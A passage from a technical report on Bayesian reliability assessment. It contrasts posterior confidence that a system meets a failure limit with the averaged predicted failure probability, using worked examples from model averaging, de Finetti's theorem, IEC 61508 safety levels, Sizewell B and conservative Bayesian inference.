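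If none of the candidates is the truth, Bayesian model averaging almost always ends up with a weight of 1 on the candidate closest to it. "Closest" means having the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures the predictive accuracy lost by using one distribution when the data come from another. A combination of several candidates may be closer still, but the method won't converge to it.

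*Stacking* looks for that combination directly. It sets aside one observation at a time, fits each candidate to the rest, and notes the probability that the candidate gives to the missing observation. It then chooses the weights that would have made the combined predictions as good as possible:

$$\max_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k}w_k\,p_k(x_i\mid x_{-i})$$

Here p_k(x_i | x_{−i}) is the probability that candidate k gives to observation i when fitted to all the other observations, and the weights w_k are nonnegative and sum to 1.

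The two methods can differ greatly, as a small example shows. An assessor believes that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The coin is actually fair, and it lands heads 45 times in 100 tosses, which is an ordinary result for a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. With ten more tails than heads, the odds are about a million to one in favour of 0.2.

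| Method | Weight on the 0.8 candidate | Predicted probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.000001 | 0.20 |
| Stacking | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The stacked prediction is much better than the other. It gives the 0.8 candidate a weight of 0.42, but the probability that the coin is the 0.8 kind, given her list, is about one in a million. According to Yao, when candidates do well on clearly different parts of the data, each stacking weight is roughly the share of observations for which that candidate fits best. The 0.8 candidate fits best when the coin lands heads, which happened on 45% of tosses, close to its weight of 0.42.

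If the assessor adopts the stacked prediction as a description of the coin, she is saying that every toss has a chance of 0.45, independently of the others. That is a new candidate, which behaves like the website that picks a server for each request. It needs its own prior and posterior, and the good fit doesn't supply them, because 0.44 and 0.46 fit almost as well.

Suppose she had started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the coin was fair, and had split the rest equally between 0.2 and 0.8. These 100 tosses are about 4.8 million times as probable with a fair coin as with the 0.2 candidate. After the tosses she would be 99.99% sure that the coin was fair, a conclusion she could not have reached from her original list.

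For the circles, Minka similarly recommends applying Bayesian model averaging to a list of combinations, assuming that one of them produced the data. The weight would then settle on the equal vote. Monteith and colleagues tested this idea, which they call *Bayesian model combination*, in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (2011). They trained ten decision trees, which are simple classifiers, on each of 50 data sets. Each tree could have a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which makes 59,049 combinations. They gave every combination the same prior probability, then averaged over the combinations, weighting each by its posterior probability.

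| Method | Average accuracy over 50 data sets |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model combination | 83.93% |
| Boosting | 83.62% |
| Bagging | 82.79% |
| Single tree | 82.37% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.64% |

Bagging gives the trees equal votes, and boosting trains later trees on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Averaging over the ten trees did worse than using a single tree, probably for the reason Minka gives. Monteith and colleagues calculate that, on 100 examples, a classifier with 95% accuracy gets 17 times the weight of one with 94%, so averaging is close to choosing one tree.

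The evidence is a little weaker than the table suggests. More than half of the gap between combination and averaging comes from three of the 50 data sets, including one where averaging scored 31% and combination scored 60%. The significance test used ranks, so these outliers don't account for its result, but it showed a clear advantage for combination over only two of the four rivals, and boosting was not one of the two.

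Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, shows how the comparison depends on where the truth lies. His candidates are three regression models, each of which predicts an outcome from a different set of three variables. He simulated 100 observations at a time from four different true models and measured how far each method's estimated coefficients were from the true ones. Lower figures are better:

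| True model | Bayesian model averaging | Stacking | Most probable candidate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the candidates | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| Variables from all three candidates | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Variables from two candidates, plus one that is in none | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Two variables from one candidate, plus two that are in none | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Bayesian model averaging does better than stacking when the true model is among the candidates, and worse when the true model resembles a combination of them. In the last row, neither method can capture the missing variables, which Clarke thinks act more like noise, and Bayesian averaging handles noise well. In every row, the Bayesian average does about as well as the most probable candidate alone, as you'd expect if nearly all the weight is on one model. These are small simulations with uncorrelated variables, and Clarke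 limits his conclusions to similar settings.

The Bayesian average can also predict better than every candidate. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated data by tossing a coin for each point. If the coin landed heads, the point had a random position x and a value y that was pure noise around zero. If it landed tails, the point sat exactly at x = 0, y = 0. The candidates were polynomial curves of degree up to 50, all of which assumed the same amount of noise at every x. The best candidate was a flat line at zero, but the posterior favoured complicated curves, and the averaged curve predicted y badly as measured by squared error.

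But the averaged distribution beat the flat line on the logarithmic score, which rewards giving a high probability to what happens. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, and say it occurs because a mixture can behave very differently from its members. Here the noise varies with x. None of the candidates allows this, but an average over many curves can, because the curves may agree closely near x = 0 and spread out elsewhere. So the posterior mass on "the noise varies with x" is 0, although both the system and the averaged prediction have that property. Grünwald and van Ommen say it is still unclear how often such things happen with real data.

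A mixture that clearly outpredicts every candidate is a sign that the list of candidates is incomplete, so any posterior mass computed from the list may be badly wrong. The mixture's properties can suggest what is missing, as the curves show, but they aren't enough evidence on their own. The assessor has to add a candidate that has the property and compare it with the others.

The statistician Andrew Gelman prefers to do this from the start. In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model* he recommends a "supermodel" that contains the original candidates and varies continuously between them. One of his reasons, given in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging*, is that a model's weight can depend heavily on a prior that hardly affects the estimates within the model. Suppose the assessor's prior for a model's unknown mean is a bell curve so wide that it is practically flat over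 the range of the data. If she makes the curve ten times wider, her estimate of the mean hardly changes, but the model's weight against its rivals falls by a factor of about ten. The posterior mass on any property that separates the models then depends on a choice she may have made without much thought.

### If only observations deserve probabilities

So far this report has treated the candidates as different ways the system could be. *Predictivists* reject this. They hold that probabilities belong to things somebody could observe, and that parameters such as "the coin's chance of heads" are useful fictions. The view goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, and Seymour Geisser in statistics and Terje Aven in risk analysis later defended versions of it. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) starts from one probability distribution over all the observations. Anyone may write this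 distribution as an average over parameter values for convenience, but the average has no special standing. The paper quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who said that statisticians should concentrate on the Roman letters, which stand for data, and not on the Greek ones, which stand for parameters.

There is a strong argument for treating the averaged distribution as a model of the system. Imagine a sealed machine that reports the results of coin tosses. Alice is certain that it tosses the same fair coin every time. Bob is certain that none of its coins is fair, and that for each toss it picks at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed one. Yet they give the same probability to every possible sequence of results, so they will accept the same bets on the results, and no record of results could favour either belief. If results are all that anyone will see, it is hard to say what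 Alice and Bob disagree about.

A more striking case in Hutter's article is the mixture used in Solomonoff induction, which averages over probabilistic candidates but agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture over deterministic programs alone. Someone who uses the second mixture assigns posterior probability 1 to "the system is deterministic", and someone who uses the first need not, although their predictions are nearly the same. A predictivist would conclude that this posterior probability comes from the notation. She would add that parameters in complicated models often have no clear meaning anyway, a point Fortini and Petrone mention in favor of the predictive approach.

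On this view there are no deeper beliefs about models for the averaged prediction to summarise. But de Finetti himself proved a theorem that gives "the system probably has P" a meaning. Without it, that claim might seem meaningless, leaving only the claim about the average.

The theorem is about *exchangeable* sequences. An assessor treats a sequence of results as exchangeable if the order makes no difference to her, so that she gives heads-heads-tails the same probability as heads-tails-heads. Suppose she would do this for a sequence of any length. De Finetti's representation theorem then states two things about her beliefs:

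1. She must be certain that the proportion of heads will settle down to some limit Z as the tosses go on.
2. Her probability for any particular sequence with k heads in n tosses must equal

$$\int_0^1 z^k(1-z)^{n-k}\,d\pi(z)$$

where π is her probability distribution for the limit Z.

A Bayesian who believed in an unknown chance z and had π as a prior would write exactly this formula. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that de Finetti's original 1929 proof covered only binary outcomes, but mathematicians have since extended it to much more general data. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states the general result as an equivalence between coherent prediction of an exchangeable sequence and Bayesian updating on an unknown law. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), the result explains the role of parameters in statistics in subjectivist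 terms.

Someone who never mentions parameters might predict heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in the n tosses so far. She gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads-tails-heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The order never matters under this rule, so the theorem applies. The π it produces is the uniform distribution, so she has been predicting as though every chance of heads were equally likely. Integrating z²(1 − z) over that distribution also gives 1/12.

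"The coin's chance of heads is above 0.9" now becomes "the proportion of heads will settle above 0.9", which is a statement about observations. Her probability for that statement is what other Bayesians call the posterior mass. Fortini and Petrone make the same point more generally. As data accumulate, the observed frequencies and the predictions approach a common limit, and the posterior describes uncertainty about that limit.

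They also describe a way of computing this posterior from the prediction rule alone. For the mobile agent that failed in two of its first ten moves, the rule gives the next move a failure probability of 3/12. The assessor generates an imaginary next move with that probability, updates the rule as if the move were real, and repeats this for thousands of moves. She then records the overall proportion of failures and starts again from the ten real moves. In about 53% of these imaginary futures, the proportion of failures settles at or below 0.245, the highest failure rate at which the two-move plan meets its requirement. This 53% is the posterior mass from the earlier calculation.

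The two claims therefore remain distinct, because one is about the next run or next few runs and the other is about where a long series of runs will end up. For the two-sided coin, a predictivist gives heads a probability of one half on the next toss but is certain that all the tosses will land the same way.

The theorem also settles most of the dispute between Alice and Bob. For a given set of exchangeable beliefs there is only one π, so people who agree about the probabilities of all the results must also agree about the long-run proportion. Alice and Bob are both certain that it will be one half. They differ only over the faces of the coins, and if somebody can open the machine and look, the faces are observable too and can have their own probabilities. I think the predictivist is right that a property which could never show up in an observation has no posterior mass worth reporting, but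 few of the properties an assessor cares about are like that.

The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the sequence could go on indefinitely. This fails when two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that holds one white and one black ball. The order of the colours is uninformative, but two whites are impossible, and no average over independent draws gives white a probability of one half and two whites a probability of zero. Finite sequences have their own representation theorem. The second condition is exchangeability, which is a judgement by the assessor and doesn't suit a system that wears out or changes as it learns. Fortini and Petrone review versions of the theorem for less regular data, including some sequences that become exchangeable only in the long run.

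### Systems used only once

Some systems have no long run of trials, such as a surgeon's operation on a particular patient or a probe's only landing attempt. *A predictive Bayesian approach to risk analysis in health care* contrasts the traditional and predictive approaches on this point. The traditional approach concentrates on "fictional parameters", such as the performance of an average patient, and treats probabilities as unknown quantities to estimate. The predictive approach concerns the individual or group under consideration. The assessor assigns a probability to the outcome based on what she knows, and there is no true probability for her to be unsure about. The paper says that model uncertainty doesn't exist on the predictive approach, although the accuracy of the models still needs attention.

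A predictivist will therefore say that "the probe's chance of crashing is probably below 1 in 1,000" adds nothing about the landing. There will be only one landing, and the assessor already has some probability that it ends in a crash. Someone who believes in objective chances, as Lewis does, will reply that the probe has a chance of crashing even if it lands only once.

A predictivist can still make several claims that the sentence might have been meant to express. The assessor can give a probability to a physical fact about the probe, such as whether a seal is cracked, because an engineer could check it. If the design will fly again, or engineers can test it many times on the ground under the same conditions, she can give a probability to the proportion of successes in a stated number of attempts. For example, the probability that at most 245 of the mobile agent's next 1,000 moves fail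 is also about 0.53, and stating it doesn't require an infinite sequence.

A predictivist can also report how easily her probability would change. In the comments under Gelman's post on larger models, readers discuss a match between the world's best boxer and the world's best wrestler. Someone who knows nothing about either sport might give the wrestler a 50% chance, the same as heads on a fair coin. But one commenter points out that it would make sense to look for more information before betting on the match, but not before betting on the coin. A predictivist can express that difference without parameters, as Pearl did, by listing the facts she might still learn and what her probability would become in each case. If there is nothing more to learn, she can report only her probability for the outcome.

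## What each claim lets you infer about the other

Reports often state one of the two claims when the reader needs the other. An engineer writes that she is 99% sure a pump fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses, but the operator wants to know the chance that it fails next time. He can infer something about that chance from her sentence, but probably much less than he expects.

### Properties that survive averaging

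A property is *convex* if mixing two distributions that have it, in any proportions, gives a distribution that also has it. "Fails in at most 1 in 1,000 runs" is convex, because an average of numbers that are at most 0.001 is also at most 0.001. "Lands heads half the time" is convex too, but "always lands the same way" is not, as the two-sided coin shows.

If every candidate model has a convex property, then any mixture of finitely many candidates has it too. Mixing the first two candidates in the right proportions gives a distribution with the property, mixing that distribution with the third candidate gives another, and so on to the end of the list. An assessor who gives a convex property a posterior mass of 1 can therefore infer that her averaged prediction has it.

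This inference can fail with infinitely many candidates. Suppose candidate 1 always runs for one step, candidate 2 for two steps, and so on, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every candidate has a longest possible run, and so does any finite mixture of them. But the average over all the candidates gives some probability to every length, so it has no longest possible run.

The extra condition is that the property must survive limits. If a sequence of distributions with the property converges in distribution, the limit must have it too. An equally weighted mixture of finitely many candidates drawn at random from the posterior has the property. By the law of large numbers, such mixtures converge to the posterior predictive as the number of draws grows, so the posterior predictive also has it. An upper bound on a failure probability doesn't need this extra condition, because an average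 of numbers no greater than 0.001 can't exceed 0.001.

The converse fails. The average for the two-sided coin is fair, although neither candidate is. A weak form of the converse holds for a limit on the failure probability. "Fails in more than 1 in 1,000 runs" is also convex, so if every candidate broke the limit, the average would break it too. If the average meets the limit, then at least one candidate must meet it, but that candidate may have very little weight. If the limit is zero, the two claims coincide, because an average of failure probabilities is zero only if every candidate with any weight has a failure probability of zero.

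When the posterior mass lies strictly between 0 and 1, it doesn't settle whether the average meets the limit. Here are two posteriors for a limit of 1 in 1,000:

| Posterior | Mass on meeting the limit | Averaged failure probability | Does the average meet the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on "never fails", 1% on "always fails" | 0.99 | 0.01 | No |
| 1% on "never fails", 99% on a rate of 0.00101 | 0.01 | 0.0009999 | Yes |

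The same can happen at any other mass between 0 and 1. If the compliant candidates are exactly at the limit and the others always fail, the average is over the limit. If the compliant candidates never fail and the others are only just over the limit, the average is under it. To infer anything more, the assessor has to know how far the candidates are from the limit.

### The gap in bits

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable an outcome is:

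$$H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

It is 0 bits for a coin that always lands heads and 1 bit for a fair coin. The entropy of the averaged prediction is never below the average entropy of the candidates, and the difference has an exact formula. Because p̄ is the weighted average of the p_θ, the assessor can write its entropy as a weighted sum over candidates, then add and subtract log p_θ(x) inside the sum:

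$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_\theta w(\theta)\sum_x p_\theta(x)\log_2\bar p(x)=\sum_\theta w(\theta)H(p_\theta)+\sum_\theta w(\theta)\sum_x p_\theta(x)\log_2\frac{p_\theta(x)}{\bar p(x)}$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the candidates from their mixture, so it can't be negative. It is the *mutual information* between model and outcome, which is how much the assessor expects to learn from one outcome about which candidate is true.

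All the coins below have an averaged probability of heads of one half, so the entropy of the average is 1 bit for each:

| Coin | Average entropy of the candidates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0 | 1 |
| From Pearl's defective machine, before any toss | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Chance of heads 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| From the gambler's basement | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| Known to be fair | 1 | 0 |

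One toss of the two-sided coin reveals which coin it is, whereas one toss of the gambler's coin reveals almost nothing.

If every candidate has an entropy of at least h, so does the averaged prediction, because that property is convex. Having an entropy of at most h isn't a convex property, so the averaged prediction can exceed h even when no candidate does. However, its entropy can exceed the candidates' average entropy by no more than the entropy of the weights, which is at most 1 bit when there are two candidates.

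A small gap also supports an inference from the average to the system. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, a gap of I bits means that the candidates' chances of heads differ from the averaged chance by a mean square of at most 0.347 × I. For the gambler's coin that is about 0.002. The posterior probability that the coin's chance of heads is 0.2 or more away from one half is therefore at most 0.002/0.04, or about 5%. (In fact it is zero.)

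The gap in bits is a poor guide to rare failures, though. In the posterior with 99% on "never fails" and 1% on "always fails", the gap is only 0.08 bits, yet the average failure probability is ten times the limit. Bounding the failure probabilities directly is better.

### Two bounds on the failure probability

Let q be the system's *failure probability*, the chance that it fails on one demand. (If the only requirement is not to fail, q is 1 minus the satisfaction function.) Let m be the posterior predictive probability that the system fails on the next demand, which is the posterior average of q.

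Suppose the assessor has confidence 1 − x that q is at most y. The candidates within the limit have a total weight of 1 − x and contribute at most (1 − x)y to the average. The others have a total weight of x and contribute at most x, because no failure probability is above 1. Therefore

$$m\le(1-x)\,y+x=x+y-xy$$

A posterior that puts probability 1 − x on a failure probability of exactly y, and probability x on certain failure, reaches this bound, so lowering it requires more information. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) derived the bound in *Confidence* to find out what an expert's statement of confidence implies about the next demand.

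For the pump, x is 0.01 and y is 0.00001, so the bound is 0.01001. The engineer's 99% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 guarantees only that the operator's probability of failure on the next use is at most about 1 in 100.

| Confidence | Claimed failure probability | Guaranteed for the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01099 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01001 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00101 |
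| 99.91% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00100 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 |

At 99% confidence, making the claim a hundred times stronger hardly changes the guarantee, because nearly all of the guaranteed figure comes from the 1% of doubt. To guarantee 1 in 100,000, an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in a figure even better than that. Bloomfield and colleagues think that real experts are unlikely to express such confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

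The bound in the other direction is as short. The candidates whose failure probability is at least t contribute at least t times their total weight to m, and the rest contribute at least zero. Therefore

$$\Pr(q\ge t\mid D)\le\frac{m}{t}$$

If the averaged prediction of the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, then by Markov's inequality there is at most a 10% chance that the system's own failure probability is 1 in 1,000 or worse. An averaged prediction 100 times below a limit is enough for 99% confidence that the system is within that limit.

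If the average is exactly at the limit, m/t is 1 and the bound gives no information. If the average is slightly under the limit, the bound gives almost none. For example, if the limit is 1 in 1,000, and 90% of the posterior is on a rate 5% above it and 10% is on a rate of zero, the average is 0.9 × 0.00105, or 0.000945. That average meets the limit, but the probability that the system meets it is only 10%.

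The breach in this example is likely but small. It can't be both likely and large when the average is at the limit, because the posterior can then put at most half its weight on rates at least twice the limit, and at most a tenth on rates at least ten times the limit.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers meet this problem when they classify safety equipment. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of computer-based systems, sorts safety functions into *safety integrity levels*. For a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, level n means an average probability of failure on demand between 10^−(n+1) and 10^−n. Level 2 runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the less strict level 1 runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

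An assessor who places a system in level 2 is usually unsure of its failure probability. Bloomfield and colleagues represent her belief with a *log-normal* distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the failure probability follows a bell curve. On an ordinary scale this gives a hump with a long tail towards high failure probabilities. The tail pulls the mean above the *mode*, the single most likely value:

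$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{mode}}=e^{1.5\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the width of the bell curve. They hold the mode at 0.003, near the middle of level 2 on a logarithmic scale, and vary the width.

| | Narrow curve | Wide curve |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely failure probability | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Mean failure probability | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Confidence in level 2 or better | About 99% | About 67% |

With the wide curve, the system is probably in level 2 or better, and its most likely failure probability, 0.003, is well inside the level 2 band. But the predicted failure probability is 0.01, on the boundary with level 1. If she were slightly less sure, the average would move into level 1, but the system would still probably be in level 2 or better. A plug-in model fixed at the mode would not show this, because its failure probability would be 0.003 however wide the curve was.

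The edition of the standard that Bloomfield and colleagues examined requires 70% confidence in evidence from operating history, just above the 67% at which the average crosses the boundary. They recommend that assessors claim one level below the one the evidence indicates, and report that safety assessors already do this informally. Where the case rests on the quality of the development process and not on test results, they suggest going down at least two levels.

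The log-normal shape matters a great deal. If we know only that someone is 67% confident the failure probability is at most 0.01, the general bound allows a predicted failure probability of up to about 0.34, whereas the log-normal curve gives 0.01. To see whether lopsided beliefs are realistic, Bloomfield and colleagues ran an exercise with 12 experts on safety systems. The experts judged a safety function from a nuclear research project four times, first after a 20-minute presentation, then after individually asking for more information, then after a presentation of everything the others had asked for, and finally after a group discussion.

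Three of the experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90% confident that it was in level 2 or better, yet their average failure probability was 0.01, again at the boundary. An average of 0.01 therefore went with 67% confidence for the log-normal curve and about 90% for the experts, so a reader can't convert one figure into the other without knowing the shape of the belief. Twelve people judging one system are weak evidence about how experts think in general, but they are enough to make the lopsided shape plausible, which is all Bloomfield and colleagues use the exercise for.

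### Sizewell B

The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s shows how people handle the two claims when a decision depends on them. The software for shutting down the reactor in an emergency had to have a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, but experts in the industry couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*).

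A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of defence and could support a stronger claim than before. The regulators accepted the software at the revised figure, based on evidence of how the developers had built it and extensive analysis of the code. Tests after licensing supported that figure with high confidence.

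Bishop and colleagues recall that the reasoning at one stage seemed to be that if we are reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, we can claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as the true value in the calculations for the rest of the plant. According to the bound, without further evidence, a guarantee of 1 in 1,000 for the next demand requires 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000, which is far more than "reasonably confident" suggests.

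Even then, the guarantee is about the averaged prediction. An assessor who is 99.91% confident that the software's failure probability is no worse than 1 in 10,000 may still give a probability of 0.09% to its being worse than 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues sometimes write as though their argument made the assessor certain that it is below 1 in 1,000. Their mathematics supports using that figure for a randomly chosen demand, which is what the plant calculation needed, but the assessor may still doubt that the software is that reliable.

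Tests can supply the missing information about the tail. In Bishop and colleagues' example, a system handles 4,602 demands without failure, which supports 99% confidence that its failure probability q is below 0.001. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, derive the 4,602 figure from a uniform prior. After n demands without failure, the posterior probability that q is above 0.001 is 0.999^(n+1), which first drops to 1% or less at n = 4,602. The classical, non-Bayesian calculation gives 4,603. The reactor test that prompted their paper required 5,000 demands.

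The same posterior gives a predicted failure probability of 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 4,604. Here are the exact figures beside what the two bounds would give somebody who knew only one of the claims:

| Quantity | From the full posterior | From the other claim alone |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next demand fails | 0.00022 | At most 0.011 |
| Probability that q is above 0.001 | 0.01 | At most 0.22 |

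Littlewood and Wright warn that people may treat 99% confidence as near certainty and take the failure probability to be 1 in 1,000. They call this "dangerously misleading", because there is a 1% chance that the failure probability is anywhere between 0.001 and 1. They are right if the reader has only the confidence statement without the posterior, or has no reason to trust the prior behind it. But with their uniform prior, that 1% chance adds only about 0.000012 to the predicted failure probability, so 1 in 1,000 would be a cautious figure for the next demand.

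All these figures assume that the test demands resemble real ones and that the testers recognise every failure. An assessor who doubts either assumption should have less than 99% confidence after the same 4,602 successes.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An engineer could fairly object that nobody who is 99% sure of a pump believes there is a 1% chance that it fails every time. Bishop and colleagues agree, calling the bound too conservative for practical use when the only input is a prior belief.

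The simplest remedy is to limit how bad the doubtful candidates can be. Bloomfield and colleagues mention an assessor who is sure that she isn't wrong by more than a factor of 100. For the pump, the doubtful 1% could then fail in at most 1 in 1,000 uses, and the bound becomes

$$0.99\times0.00001+0.01\times0.001\approx0.00002$$

This is 500 times better than 1 in 100. They add that the whole improvement depends on such a limit, which is harder to defend.

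The other remedy is to use test results. A pump that always fails can't get through even one test, so a single success rules out the candidate responsible for the worst case. Researchers at City University in London have built a method on this idea, *conservative Bayesian inference*. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, set out its steps. The assessor:

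1. chooses the posterior quantity that she wants to report;
2. writes down the probability of the test results for each possible failure probability;
3. turns her prior evidence into a few constraints, such as "99% confident that q is at most 0.0005";
4. considers every prior that satisfies these constraints;
5. reports the worst value that any of them gives for the chosen quantity.

She never has to say how her belief is spread within the constraints. Adding constraints makes the answer less pessimistic, and if they fix the prior completely, the method becomes ordinary Bayesian inference.

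Bishop and colleagues work this out for the predicted failure probability after n demands without failure. The worst prior still has two points, with weight 1 − x at y and weight x at another value z, but z is no longer 1. The successes nearly rule out a very high z, and a very low z barely raises the predicted failure probability, so the worst z lies in between. It moves towards y as successes accumulate.

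Take an expert who is initially 99% confident that q is at most 0.0005. After 50 successes, the worst z is about 0.02. A system that fails on 1 in 50 demands has a 36% chance of getting through 50 of them, so the tests have only weakened this suspicion. But its contribution to the prediction is now small:

| Demands without failure | Worst-case predicted failure probability | The same, if she also gives "no faults at all" a prior probability of 0.5 |
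|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.010245 |
| 1 | 0.003011 | 0.002759 |
| 10 | 0.000852 | 0.000599 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000318 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000189 |

The middle column never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes. The expert has said nothing about how her belief is spread below 0.0005, so the worst prior puts all of it exactly there. Bishop and colleagues think this too is more pessimistic than most experts would be. A belief that the software may be free of faults removes the floor, as the last column shows. They suggest that experts can argue for this more easily than for a tiny but nonzero failure probability, for instance where the software is very simple and somebody has formally verified parts of it. (A probability of fault-freeness also sets a floor under the chance of surviving any number of demands, as Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating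 the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out.)

If the engineer is 99% confident of 1 in 100,000 and the pump then works 1,000 times in a row, the method gives a worst-case prediction of about 1 in 73,000, which is much better than 1 in 100. The informal reasoning at Sizewell B also looks better. With 99% prior confidence in 1 in 10,000, four demands without failure bring the worst-case prediction below 1 in 1,000.

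So the objection to the bound holds once there are tests, but the improved figures depend heavily on the prior confidence. With a uniform prior, a thousand successes would give a predicted failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all the difference between that and 1 in 73,000 comes from the engineer's 99% prior confidence, which she must be able to defend with evidence other than those tests. The experts at Sizewell B could not agree on that prior confidence.

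### Cautious about which claim?

A prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for the other. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn about this in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. If an assessor thinks that software is either perfect or certain to fail, and gives certain failure a substantial probability, her prior seems very pessimistic. But after one success she must conclude that the software is perfect, which is the most optimistic conclusion possible.

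The worst prior for "the system probably meets the limit" is different again. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that q is at most 1 in 10,000 and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where successes have most trouble ruling it out. After n successes her worst-case confidence is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.9999^n}{0.9\times0.9999^n+0.1\times0.999^n}$$

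which reaches 95% after 830 demands. For the prediction, the worst place for the doubtful 10% before any tests is certain failure. If she wants to report both claims, she has to find the worst case for each separately.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that what counts as cautious in this method depends on the claim, and they show how many more successes caution can require. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 successes are enough for about a 99% probability that the next 46 demands all succeed. They then kept only the uniform prior's probabilities that q is below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior that agrees with those three probabilities requires 46,861 successes for the same prediction. An assessor who chose the uniform prior for convenience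 would therefore need about 42,000 fewer successes only because of the details of its shape.

Recent work on self-driving vehicles uses the method mainly for posterior mass. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to a new operating context, with evidence that conditions there are easier. In its example, the prior confidence is 0.8 and the required failure probability is 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context, the worst-case confidence is 0.844 with no experience from the old context and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context. By itself, 0.899 confidence in 1 in 1,000 guarantees only that the predicted failure probability is at most about 0.10. The test results would support a much lower figure, but getting it requires a separate calculation for the prediction.

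These calculations also treat successive demands as independent once q is fixed, which is doubtful for a vehicle that meets similar conditions one after another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds the assessor's doubts about independence to the model, so the worst case covers them too.

Observed failures can reduce worst-case confidence to zero. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether a vehicle needs to intervene. It can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, and the claim concerns its total error rate. Suppose the assessor knows which kind of error occurred but has set a minimum only on the total. Her assumptions then allow a prior in which every sufficiently accurate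 monitor makes only the other kind of error. Under that prior, one observed error rules out all the accurate monitors, so her worst-case confidence is zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

If the log had recorded only that an error occurred, and not its type, the same assessor would have kept some confidence and could have rebuilt it with more successes. Salako and Muhammad conclude that coarse data can make a supposedly cautious claim dangerously optimistic. Her zero confidence depends on an extreme prior that few assessors would hold, much as the original bound depended on a pump that always fails. But she can't justify extra confidence by discarding information about the error. If she has evidence that even accurate monitors sometimes make each kind of error, she can give each kind its own minimum rate. A finite number of further successes will then bring her confidence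 back to 95%.

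## Repeated use and many copies

The bounds on the failure probability were for a single run, but operators usually want to know about many runs, or about several copies working side by side. Confusing the two claims does the most harm in these cases, where people may be tempted to multiply the single-run figure.

Suppose two assessors each give their own system a 1% chance of failing on its next run. The first thinks her system either always fails or never fails, and gives "always" a probability of 1%. The second is certain that each run of his system has an independent 1% chance of failing.

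| | 1% credence in "always fails" | Certainty of a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Next run fails | 1% | 1% |
| At least one failure in 100 runs | 1% | 63% |
| At least five failures in 100 runs | 1% | 0.3% |
| All 100 runs fail | 1% | 1 in 10^200 |
| Next run fails, after one clean run | 0 | 1% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99^100. For the first assessor, every event in the table before the last row has the same probability, because if any run fails, they all do. After a single clean run, she can rule out later failures, but the second assessor's next run is as likely to fail as before.

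Both assessors expect one failure in 100 runs, because expected values add whether or not the runs are independent. If every failure does the same harm and the operator completes all 100 runs whatever happens, the probability of failure in a single run is enough to calculate the expected harm. Calculating almost anything else about the 100 runs requires more information.

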